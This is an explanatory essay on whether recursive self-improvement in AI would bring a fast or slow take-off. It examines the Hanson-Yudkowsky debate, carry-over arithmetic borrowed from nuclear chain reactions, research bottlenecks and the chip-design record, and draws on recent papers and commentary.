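# Whether Recursive Self-Improvement Is Slowed by Sequential, Specialist Research

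## Two pictures of how AI could improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. Companies that build AI already use it in their own research, and people who study the field disagree about where this leads. Some expect AI to go from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it within months. Others expect the same change to take years or decades, because progress in AI depends on solving many separate problems, each with its own experts and experiments, and the answer to one may be of little use on the next.

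The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would work on, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

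The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". An intelligence explosion requires many rounds of improvement, with each machine able to improve on the last, and Good gave no reason why later rounds should go as well as the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a series of economic models of this loop and found that an explosion need not follow even when AI can do the research. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or an input that AI cannot supply may limit progress.

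Writers since Good have used "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term in its report *When AI builds itself* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses it far more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He includes every case from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or soon fizzle out. The broad sense is better for a question about speed because it doesn't assume an answer. Recursive self-improvement in that sense has begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by people at universities, policy institutes and AI companies, reports that AI systems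 now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

### How companies improve a model today

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on its training material. To improve a model, researchers start with an idea, such as a different network design, a better mix of data or a way to calculate the adjustments with less computation. They try the idea on small models first because a full-size trial is too expensive to run for every idea.

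The ideas that survive are combined in one large training run, which uses a great many chips to train a single model and can take three months or more. Shorter rounds of further training, called post-training, then improve particular skills such as mathematics or programming. Staff test the model for abilities and dangers before the company puts it to use. One use is the company's own research, where the new model helps to write code and run experiments for its successor. People still play important roles in this cycle. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that humans select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

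All of this concerns software, but AI can also become more capable through better hardware or more hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these three sources of progress as feedback loops, each with its own delay.

| Source of progress | What AI would improve | Delay before the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Training methods, data, post-training, ways of using a finished model | About three months to train a new leading model; much less for post-training |
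| Better chips | Chip designs and the technology inside chip factories | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print a stock of chips |
| More chips | The number of factories and the machines that equip them | Years to build a factory |

The middle row covers a wide range of times. Factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many new chips as the world already has would take about a year. Ord finds an even wider range across all the loops. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold (the surrounding program that lets a model use tools and keep notes) in seconds, while a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He doubts that the very short loops could continue for long by themselves. A model that keeps redesigning its scaffold while its weights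 stay the same would presumably soon run out of things to fix.

Arguments for a fast take-off rely mostly on software improvements. A company can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, on chips it already owns.

### One discovery, two outcomes

Suppose a lab finds a training method that reaches a given level of ability with half the computing power.

In the first picture, the lab uses the new method to train its next model on the same chips, and the model is more capable than it would otherwise have been. The lab sets copies of that model to work on AI research. The copies are better researchers than their predecessors, and they soon find another improvement, perhaps a better way to generate practice problems for training. The lab uses it to train the following model, which finds the next improvement. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic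 Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that machines which had made themselves smarter "would spot still further opportunities for improvement". This is in-place discovery, in which a system finds an improvement and applies it to itself or its copies, with no publication, teaching or adoption by others in between.

The number of copies matters as much as their quality. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that future AI systems with expert skill will need no more computing power to run than today's. The estimate covers only how much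 work the chips could support, not how much of that work would be worth doing.

The lab's new method doesn't itself add to this headcount, because cheaper training produces a better model for the same money, and only cheaper running produces more copies. Chan and colleagues treat both as growth in a single workforce by assuming that gains in capability translate proportionally into extra researchers, which they admit is open to question. The assumption could understate the gain, since one brilliant researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones can. It could also overstate it, since a model that has become much better at writing training code may be hardly any better at the next problem.

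In the second picture, the lab finds the same method and makes the same gain, but once training is cheap, something else holds it back. For example, the chips may not exchange data quickly enough to take full advantage of the method. The hardware engineers who know how to fix this work for other companies. Davidson and colleagues observe that chip research often relies on specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice. Little of it reaches an AI lab as training data, so the lab's improved model may not be much help. The engineers must first hear about the new method, which the lab may well prefer to keep secret. Then they must learn enough about it to see what it requires of a chip before they can design, test and manufacture one. By the time the chips arrive, the obstacle is somewhere else, perhaps in biology, where a model learns from laboratory results that are slow and somewhat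 expensive to get.

In this second picture, AI still gets better every year, but each improvement adds little to the ability to make the next. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated much the same question at length in writing, and they later published the debate as a book.

### The bottleneck argument

An intelligence-amplification problem is a research problem whose solution makes a mind or an AI system better at solving problems, including further research problems. The case for a slow take-off rests on six premises.

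1. Solving one intelligence-amplification problem helps little with solving the next.
2. There are many such problems, and none of them is decisive.
3. Each problem needs its own specialists.
4. Results must spread before others can build on them.
5. Many of the steps must happen in order, each waiting for the result of an earlier one.
6. Automated researchers inherit these limits.

Therefore, take-off is slow.

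Premises 1 and 2 support the conclusion only when taken together. If one discovery were worth more than all the others combined, it would hardly matter that the others were largely unrelated. And if each solution made the remaining problems easier, a long list of problems would not be much of an obstacle.

Premises 3 and 4 describe how human science works. A person can master only so much in a lifetime, so knowledge is spread across many people, who have to communicate it to each other. Premise 5 describes a limit set by the problems themselves, which adding workers does not ease. If twenty improvements each need a fresh three-month training run before work on the next can start, they take five years, whether the lab employs a thousand researchers or 20 million. If the lab could instead add each improvement to an existing model in a day, all twenty would take less than three weeks. Chan and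 colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible, but they accept that some problems must be solved in sequence. They give this as one reason why growth formulas that reach infinite progress in finite time cannot be literally true.

The last premise, premise 6, is the most contestable. Someone could accept the first five as a fair description of human research and still expect a fast take-off, reasoning that one model can train on the literature of every field at once and that any improvement to its weights improves all its copies. A defender of premise 6 can answer that unwritten know-how is missing from the training data, and that an experiment takes as long for a machine as for a person. Cunningham and colleagues add that if AI agents can do only some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste in choosing what to work on, human labour remains the bottleneck however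 good the agents become at the rest.

The conclusion can hold even if some of the premises are false. A long chain of slow steps would be enough to support it, but the need for specialists would not be enough if a lab could produce an AI specialist on demand.

### Slow, fast and never

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a take-off fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now consider that very unlikely, because computing power is limited and a new AI model takes about three months to train. Even with very aggressive settings, a model of take-off gives a duration of months. In the current debate, then, a fast take-off lasts months, or weeks at the extreme, and a slow one lasts several years or more. Chan and colleagues similarly define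 an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less. At ten times today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

A bottleneck can slow a take-off or prevent it, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a system 10 per cent better, and each later gain is half the size of the one before: 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. The system never gets more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start, however many rounds follow and however short they are. Weak carry-over from one round to the next prevents a take-off. Now suppose each gain is a fifth larger than the last, so that 10 per cent leads to 12 and then to 14.4, and each round takes three months. After ten rounds, or two and a half years, the system is about nine and a half times as good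 as it was at the start. Longer rounds would only delay this growth.

Most of the bottleneck argument is about delay. Results take time to spread and there are waits between steps, which make each round longer but no less productive. If carry-over is low enough, however, Premise 1 implies that there is no take-off at all.

The feedback loop with the longest delays may also be the most likely to sustain accelerating progress. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that better software could do this by itself at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for better chips and about 80 per cent for more chips, the loop with the longest delays. They warn that these numbers are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. They rate the last loop highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots themselves makes growth accelerate.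 In a tentative calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback from AI into AI research is currently too weak to keep progress accelerating without more human labour or training compute, though they think it is growing stronger.

Progress could also jump to a higher speed and stay there. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then levelled off, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would have made in a decade. Ord thinks this could be dangerously fast even without further acceleration.

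## Whether one improvement makes the next easier

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build a self-improving loop that included people. His 1962 paper *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers for "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). Designing computer tools is itself a complex problem, so people who used the tools ought to become better at designing the next ones. Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping. He later argued that an organisation should work on its ordinary business, on better ways of doing that business, and on better ways of finding improvements, and that most organisations neglect the last.

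Engelbart's team made a lot of progress. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never raced ahead of the rest of the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his colleagues dispersed. His inventions spread slowly through the ordinary growth of the computer industry.

We would expect this if solving one intelligence-amplification problem helps little with solving the next, which is Premise 1 of the bottleneck argument. But a single project can fail for many reasons, and loss of funding is an obvious one.

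### UberTool

In blog posts from November 2008, Robin Hanson used Engelbart's story to challenge anyone who expects a small group of AIs to improve themselves and pull ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts along with Yudkowsky's answers.

Hanson asks what would persuade a venture capitalist that the business plan of a hypothetical company, UberTool, had even a tiny chance of working. UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep almost all of its improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

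Hanson granted that loops of mutually improving tools exist and contribute to economic growth. But he thought they usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that were strong and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He thought Engelbart was the best real candidate for an UberTool, because Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century before almost anyone else and computer tools offered a tighter loop than most. Hanson asked why a team of AI minds should take over the world when Engelbart's team came nowhere near doing so. He thought Engelbart's team fell short because tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones.

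In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to build an UberTool. He gave a different reason, which was that Engelbart's tools improved the wrong part of the work. If Engelbart expected easy cutting and pasting to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their labour goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. The rest of the labour is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain, and a text editor doesn't change the brain. The insight an engineer needs to design a better text editor also comes from the brain.

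There is a second loss because a small firm makes only a little of the progress it relies on. It buys its chips and electricity from others and uses other people's research. If it makes 1 per cent of that progress itself, a tool that makes its staff 50 per cent more productive raises its overall rate of progress by half a per cent.

### Improving the product and improving the improver

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Such a compiler may become 50 per cent faster when run on its own code, but it gets no better at finding ways to speed up code, so a second pass finds nothing new. EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb, got slightly further. It changed some of the rules it used for changing rules, made a few more improvements with them, and then stopped improving.

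If an AI system invents a better way to store and retrieve memories, and it uses such a method itself, it can install the new one. A better system then looks for the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought that nothing in human history was quite like this. Writing and science changed what people know and how they work together, but the brain's circuitry stayed more or less the same. He therefore regarded the record of people making better tools as a poor guide to machines that can rewrite themselves.

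The distinction is useful, but it is a matter of degree. A system with a better memory may be much better at the next research problem or hardly better at all, and we can't tell which from the fact that it changed its own code. Hanson made a related complaint about the word "recursive". If it means accelerating growth, we don't yet know whether any given AI system is recursive. Many things are recursive if the word only means a loop in which each thing helps the next, but whether any of them accelerates is still an open question. Answering it requires knowing how much each gain contributes to the next.

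### The arithmetic of carry-over

Yudkowsky borrowed a measure from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists call the average number of further splittings that each one causes *k*. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team tested the first nuclear reactor by drawing out its last control rod a little at a time. After each early pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off, because *k* was still below 1. The final pull raised *k* to 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes for the twenty-eight minutes that Fermi let the reactor run, increasing by a factor of about 16,000.

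For self-improvement, *k* measures the size of the further gain that each gain makes possible. In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies this return on reinvested thinking as the key issue in Good's argument.

If the first gain has size 1, it leads to a gain of *k*, which leads to a gain of *k* × *k*, and so on. Call the total *S*. Everything after the first gain is simply *k* times the whole series, so *S* = 1 + *kS*, which gives

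*S* = 1 / (1 − *k*)

when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 1 or above, the total has no limit.

| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

The last column changes completely at *k* = 1, but the difference is small in the early rounds. After five rounds, a loop with *k* = 0.9 has gained 4.1 and a loop with *k* = 1.1 has gained 6.1. Someone measuring progress roughly could easily confuse the two, even though the first is almost halfway to its ceiling and the second has no ceiling.

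The formula also explains why the radiation in Fermi's reactor settled at a higher level after each of the early pulls of the control rod. A loop with *k* below 1 dies out without outside input, but it amplifies any input it gets. If human researchers keep making discoveries of their own, a loop with *k* = 0.5 turns each one into a total of two, and a loop with *k* = 0.9 turns each one into ten. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes progress five times as fast without causing an explosion.

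Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI should either stall almost at once or take off. He thought a middle course very unlikely, because only an exact law of diminishing returns would let the AI pass through what he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". His argument is persuasive for a machine working alone, but much less so while people still do part of the research, because their work keeps a weak feedback loop going. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, which amplifies progress, and tentatively estimate that today's feedback is too weak for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

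Two cautions apply to all these figures. First, *k* for a real loop can only be an average over very different improvements. Uranium atoms are all alike, but an AI can't make the same discovery twice, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Second, *k* may rise as AI takes over more of the research and fall as the easy ideas run out.

The growth that *k* = 1 describes also depends on the unit of gain. It is linear if a gain of 1 means a fixed amount of extra ability, and exponential if it means a doubling of ability.

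### Gain per step and time per step

How fast a feedback loop grows depends on how long each round takes, as well as on the loop's strength, *k*. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of only 1.0006, yet its output doubled in two minutes. Doubling at that *k* takes about 1,155 rounds, so each round must have lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If each round had taken three months, like the training of a leading AI model, one doubling would have taken almost 290 years.

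Ord centres *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* on this separation. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before, any number of steps will fit into 24 months. If every step takes 12 months, ten steps take ten years. With *k* = 2, a very strong loop, the total gain after five such years is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 31. That growth is enormous, but the gains arrive only once a year, and the first year brings only the original gain.

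Many mathematical models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, so they miss the effect of the time each step takes. Suppose ability starts at 1 and its yearly growth equals the square of its present level. If growth is continuous, ability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the system can only improve itself once a year, the same rule takes it from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. Ord proves that no growth rule can reach infinity in a finite time while the time per generation stays above some fixed minimum. Growth can still be fast, as the jump from 42 to 1,806 shows, but a sudden take-off needs either huge gains in single steps or steps that get shorter.

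Mathematicians call infinite growth in finite time a singularity. In Ord's analysis, it requires both that the times of all the steps add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to an infinite one.

The steps also have to shorten quickly enough for unlimited improvement to happen in a finite time. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the step), the hundredth step ends after a little more than five years, but the total time has no limit. If each step takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and even a constant gain per step adds up to unlimited improvement. The gains can also shrink a little, because the sum of 1, a half, a third, a quarter and so on grows without limit.

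Shorter steps still can't rescue a loop with weak carry-over: at *k* = 0.5, the total ends at 2 however fast the loop runs.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If three months were the shortest possible step, the halving generation times would go 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months, and the loop would settle at four steps a year. Any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per step.

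Published trends often report a doubling time, which combines the size of each improvement with the time it takes. A system that doubles with one improvement every month has the same doubling time as a system that quadruples with one improvement every two months, but the first has twice as many chances to build on its own results.

### Faster computers and the design of computer chips

The computer industry has run a loop of this sort for decades. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every eighteen months to two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Progress stayed roughly exponential, whereas the doublings should have come closer together if faster computers had made design much faster.

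One reading is that carry-over in chip design is low. Another is that the loop always ran through human engineers, who didn't get faster. Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment that bears on both, in which engineers at the chip maker Intel keep their current knowledge but get computers from ten years earlier, or sealed computers from ten years in the future. In 2008 he guessed that a doubling of computing power would take perhaps nineteen months with the old machines and seventeen with the new ones, instead of eighteen. At one doubling every eighteen months, computing power grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so his guess implies that a hundred times more computing would speed up chip design by about 6 per cent.

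Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel and invited correction from anyone who did. The true effect may well be larger. Chip designers spend a lot of time waiting for simulations and checks to finish, and nobody could lay out a modern chip's billions of transistors by hand. Designers may have needed better computers just to keep up with designs that grew more complicated every year. If so, the computers did help, but the growing difficulty of the work offset the gain.

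Yudkowsky then supposed instead that the engineers are software running on the chips they design, so that a chip twice as fast makes them think and work twice as fast. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the whole series fits into three years. Giving these engineers chips from six doublings ahead would speed up their progress 64-fold, rather than by a few per cent. Ord recounts that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a similar series in 1985, with a first doubling of two years and a singularity after four.

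Neither version is a forecast. Yudkowsky said his was not "the tiniest bit realistic", and Ord lists what the simple series leaves out: sustaining Moore's law has required more and more labour and capital, new kinds of chip take time to bring into production, and there must be a physical limit somewhere.

The growing need for researchers is the strongest evidence here that one improvement does little to make the next easier. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of a chip now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Machine researchers would face the same growing difficulty.

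However, over the four decades that the estimate covers, chips went through roughly twenty doublings, a factor of about a million. If the researchers had sped up along with the chips, a problem eighteen times as hard would barely have slowed them down. This comparison overstates the possible speedup, since factories don't speed up with the chips they make and transistor counts aren't the same thing as speed. Still, a million is so much larger than eighteen that the human step looks like the main reason the doublings kept to a steady pace instead of accelerating.

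The two readings of the chip record are therefore compatible. Carry-over was low because most of the work depended on people, and better chips didn't make those people better at it. The record supports premise 1 for any loop in which AI speeds up part of the research and people do the rest, but it is much weaker evidence about a loop in which AI does all of the research.

### Does greater intelligence design greater intelligence?

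Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that each machine can improve on itself about as well as its makers improved on themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit in his 2010 paper *The Singularity* as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the pattern continues. After twenty-five generations, the machine is almost eleven times as intelligent as the original designers, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

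Chalmers recognized that one improvement might not make the next easier. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, returns might diminish from one generation to the next, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He still thought that a 10 per cent gain would more likely lead to a larger one. He argued that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any broad scale of minds, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing comparable.

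The example compares two people at one moment. It plausibly suggests that a little extra ability can be worth a great deal. But Turing's career is no evidence about whether a second improvement will come as easily as the first, after the easiest discoveries have been made.

Human evolution offers a longer series of improvements. Yudkowsky noted that natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed for the previous stage, and that human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. Our brains are about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. So improving brains through blind search, under roughly constant pressure, did not become sharply harder on the way to human intelligence. This is some support for Chalmers's view, but it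 is limited because the human brain did not design its own successor and the evidence stops at the human level, where a take-off would begin.

Thorstad thinks the arguments for sustained acceleration are much too weak to support so strong a claim. Besides the growing difficulty of research, he points out that performance responds weakly to added resources. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear improvement. If intelligence behaves the same way, doubling the resources behind an AI system adds only a fixed amount to its intelligence. A self-improvement loop that had to double its computing power for each such step would soon slow down.

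The best reply is that the apparent rate of improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. Measured by Elo rating, chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line. But Ord explains that a rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means about a hundred to one, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Thorstad's straight lines and Chalmers's 10 per cent steps both depend on a choice of scale that nobody has justified for intelligence in general.

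This reply shows that carry-over should be measured more specifically, by how much faster or better a system does AI research, but it doesn't show that Chalmers's premise is true. Some economic models avoid the problem by tracking the efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI labour a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion of labour and leave out gains in intelligence, so the real process could be stronger than the modelled one.

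The objection that research keeps getting harder is more difficult to answer in general, because the answer depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Economists try to measure this as *r*, the returns to research effort, but their estimates for AI software are uncertain. Even growth that accelerated through a thousandfold gain and then levelled off would transform the world, though it would fall short of the explosion Good described. Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim that each machine must surpass the last without end. They still allow for ten or twenty rounds of strong improvement, which is all that most current arguments for a fast take-off require.

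### A loop that loses something at each turn

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argues that one improvement does little to make the next easier. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 article in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI models already help to improve AI models and expects rapid progress as a result. But he argues that a take-off needs a closed loop that produces bigger gains each time and keeps running without losing efficiency, and he expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He thinks that in a few years, progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

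Some of the loss between one improvement and the next comes from the kind of research AI can automate. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) can already run experiments to lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model with a lower test loss isn't always more useful to people, and it is even less certain to be a better AI researcher. Lambert says that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which a lab must gain without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers consider many such measures at once. During Lambert's doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, there was great excitement about software that would search automatically for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

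Each additional agent helps less when many work at once. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a great deal, and some people can make good use of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas, so the ten-thousandth copy adds little. This is an important qualification to the estimate by Chan and colleagues that one company's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Lambert adds, as a smaller obstacle, that people inside a company will keep arguing over who gets its computing power, and that few would let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it as they like.

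He also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on the "complexity brake", the idea that the further science gets in understanding intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes.

Whether the loop accelerates despite friction depends on how much of each gain is lost, because *k* is what remains after the losses. If each gain would produce another 1.5 times as large without friction, losing a fifth of that makes *k* 1.2, and the loop still accelerates. Losing half makes *k* 0.75, and the total gain levels off at four times the first. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't estimate their size, which determines whether progress follows his straight line or explodes.

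Several of Lambert's frictions also come from human limits. If people can't think of 300 good tasks a day, a model that can is the obvious remedy. Lambert replies that the models will soon run into the same problem, and that the hardest discoveries, such as an entirely new way of training, need more than faster trial and error. He may be right about current models. He expects AI to take over basic model research, but not the jobs of the top researchers any time soon, because their work depends on intuition and on managing complexity. Much of that intuition is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, and taste could improve from one model to the next like any other ability. If it does, each improved model will help choose the next improvement, which Engelbart's tools did not do, and premise 1 will fail. If taste lags behind while models get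 better at writing code and running experiments, the loop will resemble the chip industry, which is fast and productive but still tied to the pace of the people who decide what to try.

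## Few large discoveries or many small ones

Suppose a take-off needs AI software to become a thousand times more efficient. If each discovery doubles efficiency, ten discoveries are enough, and one very good team might make ten in a few years. If each discovery adds only 1 per cent, it takes almost 700, which looks more like the output of a whole industry. Premise 2 of the bottleneck argument is that AI research is closer to the second case, with many problems to solve and none of them decisive.

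Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few large steps account for much of it. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he listed lumpiness among the factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Yudkowsky accepted the list, but they disagreed about how lumpy AI progress would be.

### Hanson's thousands of modules

Hanson made his fullest case in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* collected in *Our Future*. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local intelligence explosion.) Hanson took intelligence to be just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised modules. He argued that a system that innovates well across the whole range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a much better innovator needs thousands of much better ones. He thought this was far too much for a single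 project, even one as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons.

He compared believers in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging it alone. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. An earlier post, "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), mocked the same idea by imagining a general theory of betterness, whose discoverer uses it to improve himself, then the theory, and then everything else. There is no such theory because the things we want to improve have too little in common, and he suspected that mental tasks do too.

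His evidence came mostly from other kinds of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he pointed out that most academic papers get few citations, and that the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total in every field. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, and no single jump made up much of the overall gain. He added that a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, which spreads out its effect.

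Software has a similar record. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Grace of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements that accumulated fairly smoothly.

The citation record is weak evidence because it measures how often researchers mention a paper, not how much the paper improved anything. The locomotives and algorithms are more relevant, but total progress can look smooth even when individual steps are large, if many teams take them at different times. Hanson himself relied on this effect when he argued that a single firm can leap ahead with one secret innovation, while a nation grows steadily because its growth combines the efforts of many firms. A program that plays Go is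 like one firm's product, so a sudden gain there is not very surprising. He expected an AI able to do almost any mental task to grow like a nation, because it would have a nation's range of abilities.

That comparison works only if a broadly capable AI is a collection of separate parts that need separate improvements. Yudkowsky thought it was not.

### Yudkowsky's ten insights

When the two debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from a system that surpassed people, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. His main evidence was the human brain. People outcompete animals that have relied on their own skills for millions of years longer, using a single brain design that can learn to farm, sail or build engines without evolution having to work out each skill separately. He concluded that intelligence depends mostly on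 architecture (the basic design of the mind), and that good architecture depends mostly on deep insights.

Hanson attributed the same success to what people had learned and passed on. If we gave a group of humans somewhat better brains and left them in a forest, he said, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have much more accumulated knowledge. He told AI Impacts that, on his reading of the research, culture and language grew out of several modest changes to the brain. He also said that a clear architectural difference between human and other primate brains would influence his view, as would examples of single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance.

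Hanson wrote in 2014 that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. We can test the disagreement by checking whether any such choice has made a huge difference since then. If one has, his case is weaker.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves expected a long list of problems for a different reason. In their 2011 essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that building software with human abilities requires a scientific understanding of how the mind works. The more closely scientists examine a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. This is the complexity brake that Lambert quotes. Allen and Greaves expected it to slow the study of the brain, and therefore AI, however fast computers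 became.

Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts the essay attacked, replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as the essay suggested because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome holds about 50 million bytes of information once repetition is removed, and that about half of that concerns the brain. This is far too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections, so he concluded that much of the brain must consist of a few patterns repeated many times and then shaped by learning.

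Kurzweil's argument limits the length of the design but not the time people would take to find it, since a short design can be very hard to find. The argument does make it less likely that every part of intelligence needs its own theory. AI has since developed in a way that fits this picture, with programmers writing a fairly short program and training supplying nearly everything else.

AI companies also made progress without most of the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that researchers train AI systems directly on the measures they use to judge them, so performance can improve without a mature theory of why. Medicine can't work this way, because practical and ethical limits prevent doctors from running repeated trials to raise a score. The complexity brake therefore seems to have slowed AI little so far.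 It may still slow progress in abilities that nobody knows how to measure, and *The Role of Rigor* describes AI progress as rapid but uneven.

### How the predictions turned out

Hanson was hopeful about Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts about the world by hand in a logical language, but Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance of working well. With some 25 million entries, Cyc is an extreme case of progress by small contributions. By 2023, language models, which learn from ordinary text by one general method, had far surpassed it.

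Hanson predicted the importance of computing power better than Yudkowsky did. In 2008, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer of the time, or possibly one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's if it had the right program. Hanson thought that AI mostly succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously". From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the well-known advances depended on that growth.

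People looking back at the debate disagreed about whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, supported Hanson's view. Some thought it did, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that it improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. Others answered that the main difference was much more computing power, along with the engineering needed to use it, and that the central idea behind both models was simple. OpenAI hadn't published enough about GPT-4 to settle the question.

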